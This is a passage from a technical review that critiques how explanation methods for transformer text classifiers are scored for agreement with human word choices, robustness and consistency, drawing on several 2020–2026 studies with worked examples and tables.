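| Averaged attention | 1, including special tokens | No | No | Attention weights | One forward pass |
| Attention rollout | 1, including special tokens | No | No | Attention weights | One forward pass and some multiplication |

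## Human-reasoning agreement: matching the words people would choose

Human-reasoning agreement (HA) measures how closely a method's ranking of words matches a human ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME has the highest scores in both 2025 papers, up to 0.97 for film reviews. These scores are hard to interpret because the formula is unusual and neither paper gives the score of a random ranking.

### Matching words rank by rank

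Mersha and colleagues base HA on average precision, a common measure for the results of search engines. For one text they define it as

AP = (1/n) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

where the sum runs over the ranks k from 1 to n, and n is the number of words that people ranked. The term rel(k) is 1 if the method and the people have the same word at rank k, and 0 if they don't. P(k), the precision at rank k, is the number of matches in the first k ranks divided by k. HA is the mean of AP over all texts, known as mean average precision.

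In their example, people rank five words of the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic, fascinating, and delightful", and the method swaps the last two:

| Rank | People's word | Method's word | Match? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fantastic | fantastic | yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | fascinating | fascinating | yes | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | absolutely | absolutely | yes | 3/3 = 1 |
| 4 | delightful | movie | no | 3/4 = 0.75 |
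| 5 | movie | delightful | no | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Only ranks with a match count towards the sum, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Standard average precision would give 1.0, because there rel(k) is 1 if the word at rank k is any of the words people chose, and people chose all five of the method's words.

The rank-matching version reacts very differently to different mistakes. The rankings below contain the same five words, so standard average precision is 1.0 for all of them:

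| Method's ranking | Rank-matching score |
|---|---|
| fantastic, fascinating, absolutely, movie, delightful (last two swapped) | 0.60 |
| fascinating, fantastic, absolutely, delightful, movie (first two swapped) | 0.29 |
| movie, delightful, absolutely, fascinating, fantastic (human order reversed) | 0.07 |
| movie, fantastic, fascinating, absolutely, delightful ("movie" moved to the front) | 0 |

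Swapping the first two words lowers the score more than swapping the last two, because a mismatch at the top also lowers the precision at every later rank. That is reasonable if the top words matter most. The score of 0 is harder to defend. The method wrongly puts "movie" first but keeps the other four words in the human order. Each of those four is one place too low, so no word matches. A complete reversal scores higher because the middle word of the five stays in place.

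Mersha and colleagues chose rankings because, they argue, measures such as cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and intersection-over-union can give similar scores to explanations that pick out different words. This objection doesn't apply to intersection-over-union, which divides the number of words that both sides chose by the number that either side chose, and so falls whenever the words differ. They justify the strict ranking by pointing to fields such as healthcare, aerospace and nuclear energy, where misinterpreting a prediction could have severe consequences. But strictness helps only if the human order is reliable. In the example, "fascinating" doesn't obviously matter more than "delightful", and a second annotator could easily reverse them.

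### Matching words without ranks

Atanasova and colleagues use standard average precision, since the annotators of their datasets marked words without ranking them. Suppose annotators mark "fantastic", "fascinating" and "delightful" in the same sentence. The method originally ranks these words 1, 2 and 5, where the precision is 1, 1 and 0.6, so the score is 2.6 / 3 = 0.87. If "movie" moves to the front, their ranks become 2, 3 and 5, and the score falls to 0.59.

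A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that annotators marked, which is about 0.07 for film reviews and 0.49 for tweets. Using random scores, Atanasova and colleagues measured baselines of 0.079 for film reviews and 0.573 for tweets. These are higher than the shares mainly because average precision uses only the ranks where a marked word appears, and each marked word counts towards its own precision. If a marked word comes first, the precision at that rank is 1. For a 20-word tweet with 10 marked words, the expected score of a random ranking is 0.57. Because the baselines differ so much, a score of 0.6 would be excellent for a film review but barely better than random for a tweet.

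### The 2025 scores

The two tables below combine the HA scores from both 2025 papers. The Integrated Gradients row comes from the March paper by Mersha and colleagues, and the Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM rows come from the January paper.

Film reviews (IMDB):

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
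| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Attention (AMV) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Tweets:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
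| LIME | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Attention (AMV) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

LIME scores highest in nine of the ten columns, all except BERT-base on tweets, where LRP and SHAP both beat it. Mersha and colleagues describe LIME's agreement as improving with model complexity, but it drops sharply between TinyBERT and BERT-base on both collections before it climbs. With 100 texts per collection, the margin of error for a single score could be as large as ±0.1, which might explain LIME's third place on tweets but probably not the whole drop. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient also dip at BERT-base, so something about that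 classifier may be responsible. Neither paper reports how accurately the five classifiers label texts, which would be the first thing to check.

On film reviews, LRP and Integrated Gradients also show opposite trends across the same five classifiers. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement with human word choices falls from 0.64 to 0.20 for LRP and rises from 0.07 to 0.37 for Integrated Gradients. If larger models relied more on the words people would choose, a faithful method would show rising agreement, so the two methods can't both be tracking such a change.

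LIME's best score, 0.9685, is surprisingly high for such a strict formula. If the experts ranked five words per review, as in the example, an imperfect ranking can score at most 0.8, when only the fifth word is wrong. To average 0.9685 over 100 reviews, LIME would have to reproduce at least 85 of the human rankings exactly. With ten ranked words per review, it would need at least 69 exact matches. Either result would be remarkable, because reviews are long and contain many words that could plausibly come fourth or fifth.

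A score of 0.97 would be much easier to reach with standard average precision, but attention's score of 0.06 for DeBERTa-xlarge on tweets would then be hard to explain. Under the standard formula, a random ranking of a 20-word tweet with five relevant words averages 0.35, so attention would be far worse than chance.

### What the missing baselines leave unknown

A random baseline would help to settle this. For a 200-word review in which people ranked five words, a random ranking scores about 0.002 with the rank-matching formula and about 0.05 with the standard one. Attention's score of 0.07 for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews is therefore either nearly thirty times the chance level or only slightly above it, depending on the formula. Chance scores are also higher in short texts. SHAP scores higher on tweets than on film reviews for every model, but without a baseline we cannot tell how much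 of that difference comes from text length.

The papers also don't report how well the three experts agreed with one another, or how their judgements became a single ranking. Agreement between people sets a rough ceiling for a measure like HA. If two experts who rank the same review reach only 0.5 against each other, a method that scores 0.97 against the final ranking is matching something more specific than human reasoning, possibly one annotator's habits or the result of a procedure that made the rankings unusually uniform. The human ranking would be a reliable target, and LIME's score impressive, if the experts reached 0.95. But Atanasova and colleagues note that annotators show low agreement in studies where people evaluate explanations, which is a reason not to assume the experts agreed that closely.

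### The earlier scores from 2020

The 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues includes a random baseline, which the later papers lack. Its BERT scores are averages over five models trained from different seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.014 for the methods below. Occlusion masks one token at a time and records how the output changes.

| Method (BERT) | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
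| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |

LIME doesn't lead on any of the three datasets. It beats sampled Shapley values on tweets and loses to them on the other two. The best of these methods is Input×Gradient with the L2 norm, while Input×Gradient is near the bottom of the 2025 tables. The raw numbers aren't comparable across the studies, which use different formulas, texts and annotators, but if LIME had a general advantage, the methods ought to rank in a similar order in each study.

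The table also shows why scores need a baseline. LIME's 0.745 on tweets is 40 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score, while its 0.127 on film reviews is only 5 percent of the way. The film-review scores may be low partly because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average review has 835. Unless the researchers split the reviews, the model never received the end of many of them, and any words that annotators marked there count against every method.

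The two rows for Input×Gradient differ only in how the researchers combined the values for a token's embedding dimensions into one. The mean lets positive and negative values cancel, while the L2 norm prevents this by squaring them first. On e-SNLI, this choice alone moves the method's score from 0.356 to 0.624. Summing the values, a common practice with Integrated Gradients, ranks tokens in the same order as the mean. Mersha and colleagues don't say how they combined the values for either gradient method. If they summed or averaged them, that could partly explain the methods' low scores.

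Atanasova and colleagues ran the same comparison on models with random weights. For untrained BERT models, every method fell to about the level of random scores or below. LIME, for example, dropped from 0.745 to 0.570 on tweets. The agreement therefore depends on something the models learned in training, which a method that simply favoured striking words would miss.

They also suggest that better classifiers agree more with people, since BERT tends to have higher agreement than the CNN and the LSTM. But on tweets, the CNN's best agreement score is 0.816, from plain gradients, and BERT's best is 0.774, even though BERT is the more accurate classifier.

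### Does a local focus explain LIME's lead?

Mersha and colleagues attribute LIME's lead to its "localized focus". LIME approximates the model around a single prediction and concentrates on the most relevant words. They argue that gradient methods reflect the behaviour of the entire model, which adds noise in large transformers.

All the methods explain single predictions, however, so LIME isn't unusual in being local in that sense. In a narrower sense, a method is local if it considers only inputs close to the original text. LIME is more local than SHAP by this standard, since Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, and LIME does score higher. But Input×Gradient is the most local method, since it uses only the gradient at the actual text, and it has some of the lowest scores in the 2025 tables. LIME was also no less local for BERT-base than for the other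 models, yet it scored 0.47 for BERT-base on tweets.

The other half of the explanation, that LIME concentrates on a few words, is more promising. The experts ranked only the most important words, so the metric compares short lists, which suits LIME because it usually limits the number of words in an explanation. The 2020 film reviews average 56 marked tokens, and a method that scores only ten words would leave most of them tied at zero. This might explain why LIME did poorly there, if Atanasova and colleagues used such a limit.

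A simpler possible explanation is that the methods score different units. People rank words and LIME scores words, but Integrated Gradients, LRP and attention score tokens, which include word fragments and special tokens such as the classification token. If an attention ranking starts with the classification token and then lists the five human-ranked words in the correct order, every word is one place too low and the rank-matching score is 0. Neither paper says whether the researchers removed special tokens and merged fragments before ranking. A fair test would apply every method to the same list of words and recalculate the scores.

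### Agreement as a measure of plausibility

The argument for measuring agreement with people is that people have to read the explanations. A hospital might use a classifier to sort pathology reports by type of cancer, with a specialist checking its answers. If the explanation highlights the words the specialist would look for, she can check them in seconds. An explanation that highlights punctuation and a hospital's address takes longer to assess, even if it is correct. A method with high agreement may well be more useful here.

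But a method can achieve high agreement without examining the model. A dictionary that lists "fantastic" as stronger praise than "delightful" could rank the words of most film reviews in a sensible order. It would produce the same ranking for all five classifiers, including one that relied on Dana Whitlock's name, and could still get a high HA score. HA has no term for what the model does, so it measures plausibility, which Atanasova and colleagues found diverges from faithfulness in practice.

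A classifier's mistakes can also lower a method's HA score, even if the method works perfectly, because human rationales justify the correct label. If a classifier labels a positive tweet negative, a faithful explanation should point to the words that led to that prediction, and these will rarely be the ones that people marked. Atanasova and colleagues avoid this by computing word scores for the correct label, whatever the model predicted. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but for a misclassified text the scores explain an answer that the model didn't give.

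A model can also be right for reasons that no person would give. Medical text provides some evidence that useful information lies outside the words experts highlight. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that assign pathology reports to 69 primary cancer sites. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages as evidence for the site, and these averaged about 14 words, or 4 percent of a report. Metzner and colleagues assume that these rationales are highly plausible because experts chose them, but caution that they may not be faithful to the model.

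They trained one classifier on 87,252 reports and reached an accuracy of 88.5 percent. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages as training examples raised this to 88.8 percent. Adding the same number of complete reports instead raised it to 90.3 percent. A second architecture reached 90.0, 90.4 and 90.8 percent under the same three conditions. The advantage of complete reports is expected because they contain far more text, but it suggests that classifiers can learn from parts of a report that specialists don't highlight.

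Metzner and colleagues also measured "sufficiency", which is 1 minus the fall in the model's probability for its answer when it sees only the highlighted words. About 16 percent of the training passages scored 0.817 or lower, so the probability fell by at least 0.18. For these reports, the expert's evidence alone didn't fully support the model's answer. This result is less conclusive because the model was trained on complete reports, which look nothing like a few isolated words. The specialists also wrote rationales when they disagreed with the first suggestion of an earlier coding system, so the sample may lean towards difficult cases.

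### Language models as substitutes for human raters

Collecting judgements from more than a few people is expensive. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do the rating. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. It produced 138,016 ratings, each from the perspective of a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

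Unlike in HA, the rater judges a finished explanation instead of choosing words. The data are tables, such as customer records and measurements of cell nuclei, so the results don't directly apply to text classifiers.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online to validate GPT-5.4's ratings. The ratings from people and from the model had a rank correlation of 0.693, based on 32 pairs of averages from four text-only explanations of one customer's case, each rated on eight qualities. Pooling the qualities can inflate the correlation. In the main study, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also tend to rate clarity above actionability, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the model can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

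For individual qualities, the correlation between the model and the human raters ranges from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability. Each figure comes from only four explanations, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. On this small sample, the model ranked the explanations for actionability in nearly the opposite order to the human raters. This disagreement matters because actionability is the quality closest to the practical usefulness that might justify measuring agreement with people. The gap between the average ratings for clarity and actionability also suggests that an explanation can be easy to read without helping anyone decide what to do.

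For SHAP and LIME, GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings also did not agree with a test that removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the output changes. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.127 between the two. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, the prediction and a description of the task, but it could not test what the classifier had relied on.

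## Robustness: how much the scores move when the text changes slightly

If someone changes "film" to "movie" in a review and the classifier's output stays the same, the explanation should presumably stay about the same. Robustness measures this without human rationales. Mersha and colleagues define it as the average change in word scores after a small change to the text, so lower is better. By this measure, LRP's scores move between 57 and 258 times as much as those of LIME and attention. Much of that gap could come from differences in the scores' units rather than in their stability.

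### Calculating the mean average difference

1. Alter the text by masking words, deleting them or replacing them with synonyms.
2. Explain the altered text with the same method.
3. For each word k of the original, compute d(k) = |X[k] − X′[k] × rel(k)|. X[k] is the word's original score and X′[k] its new one. The term rel(k) is 1 if the word is in both versions and 0 otherwise.
4. Average d(k) over the K words of the explanation, then average the results over all texts.

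The formula doesn't match its description for words removed from the text. In the January paper, Mersha and colleagues say that rel(k) limits the comparison to words that appear in both versions. But when rel(k) is 0, the formula subtracts nothing from the original score, so a removed word counts as having changed by its full score.

Suppose a method scores "fantastic" 0.45, "delightful" 0.20, "fascinating" 0.18, "absolutely" 0.10 and "movie" 0.03. Deleting "delightful" raises "fantastic" to 0.50 and "fascinating" to 0.23 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The average change across the four remaining words is 0.10 / 4 = 0.025. The formula also includes the deleted word's drop from 0.20 to 0, which raises the average to 0.30 / 5 = 0.06, so two thirds of the measured change comes from the deleted word.

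Mersha and colleagues also don't state which alterations they used in their experiments or how many words they altered per text. They mention altering words with high or low scores. If they chose these words separately for each method, they tested the methods on different altered texts.

### The 2025 results

The rows come from the same papers as in the tables for human-reasoning agreement.

Film reviews (IMDB), lower is better:

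| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (AMV) | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0073 |
| LIME | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0061 | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.214 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.239 | 0.277 | 0.301 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.211 | 0.321 | 0.399 | 0.329 | 0.441 |
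| LRP | 0.321 | 0.543 | 0.762 | 0.855 | 0.912 |

Tweets, lower is better:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (AMV) | 0.0014 | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.0041 | 0.0051 |
| LIME | 0.0043 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | 0.0060 | 0.0068 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.132 | 0.197 |
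| Input×Gradient | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.201 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.093 | 0.272 | 0.299 | 0.328 | 0.439 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.490 | 0.568 | 0.686 | 0.822 |

The methods rank in the same order in nine of the ten columns; the exception is TinyBERT on tweets, where Integrated Gradients narrowly beats Input×Gradient. All the methods have higher scores for DeBERTa-xlarge than for TinyBERT. On film reviews, SHAP's score rises sixfold and LRP's nearly threefold. Mersha and colleagues conclude that both methods become less stable as models grow. But these numbers would also rise if the methods assigned larger word scores for larger models. For example, a more confident classifier's output is further from its output for an empty text, so SHAP has a larger total to divide among the words.

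### The problem of scale

Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten multiplies its mean average difference by ten, although every word keeps its rank. Comparing methods therefore requires a common scale, and neither paper mentions one.

In the invented example below, a researcher changes "was" to "is" in a review. Three methods score its four main words before and after:

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method C |
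|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 0.40 → 0.38 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.256 → 0.244 |
| fascinating | 0.30 → 0.31 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 0.252 → 0.248 |
| absolutely | 0.20 → 0.20 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.248 → 0.252 |
| movie | 0.10 → 0.11 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.244 → 0.256 |
| Average change | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.008 |

A and B rank the words identically before and after the change, but B looks ten times less robust. C has the best result even though its ranking reverses completely. Dividing each explanation by the sum of its absolute scores would give A and B the same result, 0.010, but C would still have the best result because its scores are so close together. In the extreme case, a method that scores every word 0 for every text has a perfect mean average difference of 0. A method that always gives every word 0.1 does equally well if removed words are left out.

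Attention has a built-in advantage because its weights add up to 1. In a 200-word review the average weight is 0.005, and the average change per word can't exceed 0.01 (2 divided by the number of words), which would require all the attention to shift to words that previously had none. Attention's result for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, 0.0073, is 73 percent of that limit. For a 20-word tweet the limit is 0.1, and the result of 0.0051 is only 5 percent of it. Attention might therefore be quite unstable on long reviews, despite having the best score in the table. This calculation assumes that Mersha and colleagues used weights that add up to 1 and averaged over all the words, which they don't specify.

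LIME may benefit in a similar way. If it scores only ten words per review, the scores of at most 20 words can change when the text is edited, and averaging over 200 words makes the change look small. LRP has no comparable limit, because large positive and negative scores can cancel in its total.

Other researchers also use measures that depend on the size of the scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests explanations of Phi-3 medium, a decoder-only model from Microsoft, by adding random noise to the token embeddings. It calculates the standard deviation of each token's score over several rounds of noise, then averages these values over the text. The paper's own method has the lowest average, but this is evidence of stability only if all the methods produce scores of similar size.

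### Sampling noise in LIME and SHAP

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) points out that LIME's explanation can change even when the text doesn't, because LIME generates new randomly perturbed copies of the text on every run. If a robustness test runs LIME only once on the original text and once on the altered text, the change it measures includes this noise as well as any effect of the alteration.

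Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the noise separately. They ran LIME again on unchanged texts and recorded what share of the top words remained at the top. They then replaced words at random with similar ones, up to a tenth of the text but allowing at least three words. Finally, they used a search algorithm, XAIFooler, to find the replacements that changed the explanation most. Their results for BERT were:

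| Texts | Top words compared | Unchanged text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (230 tokens on average) | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Short texts labelled for gender bias (11 tokens) | 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

On film reviews, rerunning LIME on the same text changed 17 percent of the top five words, and replacing random words raised this only to 20 percent. Most of the apparent sensitivity to the text was therefore noise between runs. Replacing words had a larger effect on the shortest texts, where three replaced words are more than a quarter of the total.

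More copies reduce the noise but don't remove it. Burger and colleagues varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82 to 84 percent on the two collections of shorter texts and 71.5 percent on film reviews.

SHAP has the same problem when it estimates Shapley values from a sample. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a fine-tuned BERT model's predictions on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds. They compared the runs by rank correlation, where 1 means that two runs put the words in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

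| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Top-5 words in common | Mean squared difference | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Sampled orders, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 184 |

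With 25 samples, two runs on the same review shared fewer than one of their top five words on average. Yet this estimator's scores also differed the least between runs, by an amount that rounds to zero, so any metric that averages changes in score would have rated it the most stable of the five. Yang and colleagues warn that a small difference in scores does not make explanations reliable, since the rankings can still be very different.

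They also found that stability drops noticeably even in texts of only 20 tokens and generally gets worse as texts get longer. They suggest this is because particular words and phrases can strongly affect the label, and a small sample may miss the combinations that matter.

Mersha and colleagues report no repeat runs on unchanged texts, so it is unclear how much of the change in SHAP's scores (0.026 to 0.214) comes from random sampling. Integrated Gradients, LRP and attention don't use random sampling, so for a fixed model their scores change only if the input does.

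### When the explanation ought to change

Even without noise, a change in the explanation can be correct. In the Whitlock example, replacing the critic's name is a small edit, but it changes the label to negative. A faithful explanation gives the name a high score before the edit, so it has to change afterwards. An unfaithful explanation that gives "fantastic" a high score both times would get a better robustness score.

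Testing only edits that don't change the label avoids this case. But the label's probability can still change, or the model can start to rely on different words, such as "delightful" after someone deletes "fantastic". A faithful explanation should reflect these changes.

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether unstable explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, where it passes through the model before reaching the explanation method, or directly to the output probabilities, where it affects only the explanation method. They set the noise levels so that the model's accuracy fell by similar amounts in both conditions.

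Tang and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using four datasets. As they added more noise to the embeddings, the word rankings drifted further from the originals. Noise in the output probabilities had no visible effect on the rankings or the top five words, even at the highest level. They conclude that the model is more likely than the explanation method to be the main source of instability.

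However, the second result may follow from the arithmetic. The paper doesn't specify whether each of LIME's altered copies received its own noise. If all copies of a text received the same noise, their probabilities would shift by the same constant and be rescaled by the same factor. As long as that factor was positive, the words would keep their order even if the method was fragile. If each copy received its own noise, the noise at the highest level would have a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the whole range of a probability, and it would be surprising if no words changed places.

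Tang and colleagues also used a simulation to calculate the condition number of LIME's fitting step, which limits how much a small error in the probabilities can be magnified in the word scores. For texts of 20 to 40 words it was mostly below 13, and they treat anything under 30 as stable. But their film reviews average 268 words, and they used only 200 copies per explanation, so these results may not apply to longer texts. The simulation also doesn't cover the effect of drawing new copies, which was enough to change explanations in the experiments by Burger and Yang.

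### Comparing ranks instead of scores

A robustness test can avoid the problem of scale by comparing rankings. The choice of measure still makes a large difference, as Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, demonstrate. In one of their examples, a patient describes heartburn, and the researchers change "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME's top four words go from "heartburn, eat, vomit, choking" to "heartburn, choking, puked, eat". The similarity of the full explanations ranges from 0.10 to 0.75:

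| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.5) | Words shared by the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with most weight on the shortest lists | 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | Words on both lists, divided by words on either | 0.72 |
| Spearman's footrule | How many places each word moved | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | Ranks at which the lists have different words | 0.10 |

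Kendall's tau usually counts pairs of words that have switched order. The formula in the 2025 paper instead counts mismatched ranks, so one new word near the top can create a mismatch at every later rank. This makes the formula as strict as human-reasoning agreement.

Burger and colleagues then searched for replacements that would lower the similarity to 50 percent without changing the predicted class. They explained a DistilBERT classifier with LIME and tested each measure on 50 descriptions of symptoms. The search succeeded every time with Kendall's tau, 98 percent of the time with the Jaccard index and 24 percent of the time with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5. Setting p to 0.9, which gives more weight to longer lists, reduced the success rate for rank-biased overlap to 8 percent. LIME could seem completely unstable or fairly stable depending on the measure. They consider Kendall's tau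 useless for this purpose because LIME's sampling noise alone is enough to reach the 50 percent threshold, and they generally favour rank-biased overlap.

### Flip rates for Llama and Qwen

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the software company Workday applied a ranking test to much larger models. They scored each word by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They then altered the text and checked whether the top-scoring word had changed. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it had.

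The robustness test used six kinds of alteration, including typing errors, deleted words, synonyms and translation into German and back, each at three levels of severity. With 200 texts from each of three datasets, this produced 64,800 comparisons across six models. The overlap in the last column is the Jaccard index for the top five words.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate if the label stayed the same | Top-5 overlap |
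|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The top word changed in nearly half the cases for the two encoder models and in 8 to 15 percent for the decoder-only models. Counting only cases with an unchanged label makes little difference. The larger decoders were also more stable, whereas in the 2025 papers robustness fell as encoders grew. The two studies used different models and explanation methods, and the mean average difference, unlike flip rates, depends on the size of the scores.

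When Zhang and colleagues tested LIME with BERT on short film-review snippets, its top word changed in 74 percent of 180 altered cases. Scoring words by deleting them one at a time changed the top word in 59 percent of the same cases. Mersha and colleagues describe LIME as highly robust because its scores change by less than 0.01 on average. Both findings can be correct if LIME's scores are small and its top words have similar scores.

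Some flips are unavoidable because the deleted words sometimes include the top word. The researchers deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the words, so this should happen in roughly 12 percent of cases. The decoders' flip rate for word deletion was 19.8 percent, not far above that minimum, while the encoders' was 83.4 percent.

The decoders' low flip rates could partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues handled ties. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its probability at 1.00, every word scores zero. The researchers break these ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so the same word could rank first before and after an alteration without influencing the model. They don't report how often ties occurred. Restricting the test to cases where the model's label stays the same doesn't solve this, because a very confident model rarely changes its label.

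The encoder RoBERTa kept its label in 100 percent of cases, to three decimal places, even though some alterations deleted a fifth of a short text. This is unusually steady for a working classifier, and the researchers don't report the models' accuracy. An output layer that wasn't properly trained could produce the same pattern, because its label would be nearly constant and the top word would depend on tiny differences in probability.

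Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and size, because even the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. They also caution that a stable explanation can still be misleading.

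## Consistency: whether similar models get similar explanations

A consistency test compares explanations of the same text across different models, unlike a robustness test, which alters the text for a single model. To get two similar models, researchers train the same architecture twice from different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples).

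The two models may give a text the same label for different reasons. If one has learned to rely on Dana Whitlock's name and the other on "fantastic", faithful explanations of their predictions have to differ. A good consistency score therefore requires the explanations to differ most on the texts where the models differ most internally. Mersha and colleagues measure that internal difference with attention weights, which guarantees a near-perfect score for the attention-based method in their comparison.

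### Calculating the correlation

1. Fine-tune two models with the same architecture from different seeds.
2. For each text, average each model's attention weights over its L layers, Ā = (1/L) Σ Aₗ, and compute the distance between the two averages.
3. Explain both models' predictions with the method under test, and compute the distance between the two sets of word scores.
4. Rank the texts by attention distance and again by explanation distance, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

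If no texts tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and N is the number of texts. It ranges from 1, when the two rankings are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

The cosine distances below are invented. A distance of 0 means the two models' scores are proportional, and 1 means they are unrelated.

| Text | Attention distance | Method A | Method B | Method C |
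|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| **Consistency (ρ)** | | **0.8** | **1** | **−1** |

Method A ranks texts 2 and 3 in the wrong order, so the rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Method B gets a perfect score even though its explanations for the two models are almost unrelated, while Method C gets the worst possible score with nearly identical explanations. The name "consistency" is misleading here because the correlation depends only on the order of the distances, not their size.

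Mersha and colleagues don't report how many models they trained or how many texts they used for this metric. They name cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as possible measures but don't say which one they chose. They also allow the two models to predict different labels, but don't specify whether the two explanations would then be for the same class.

### The 2025 results

The rows come from the same papers as in the earlier tables.

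Film reviews (IMDB), higher is better:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (AMV) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| LIME | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
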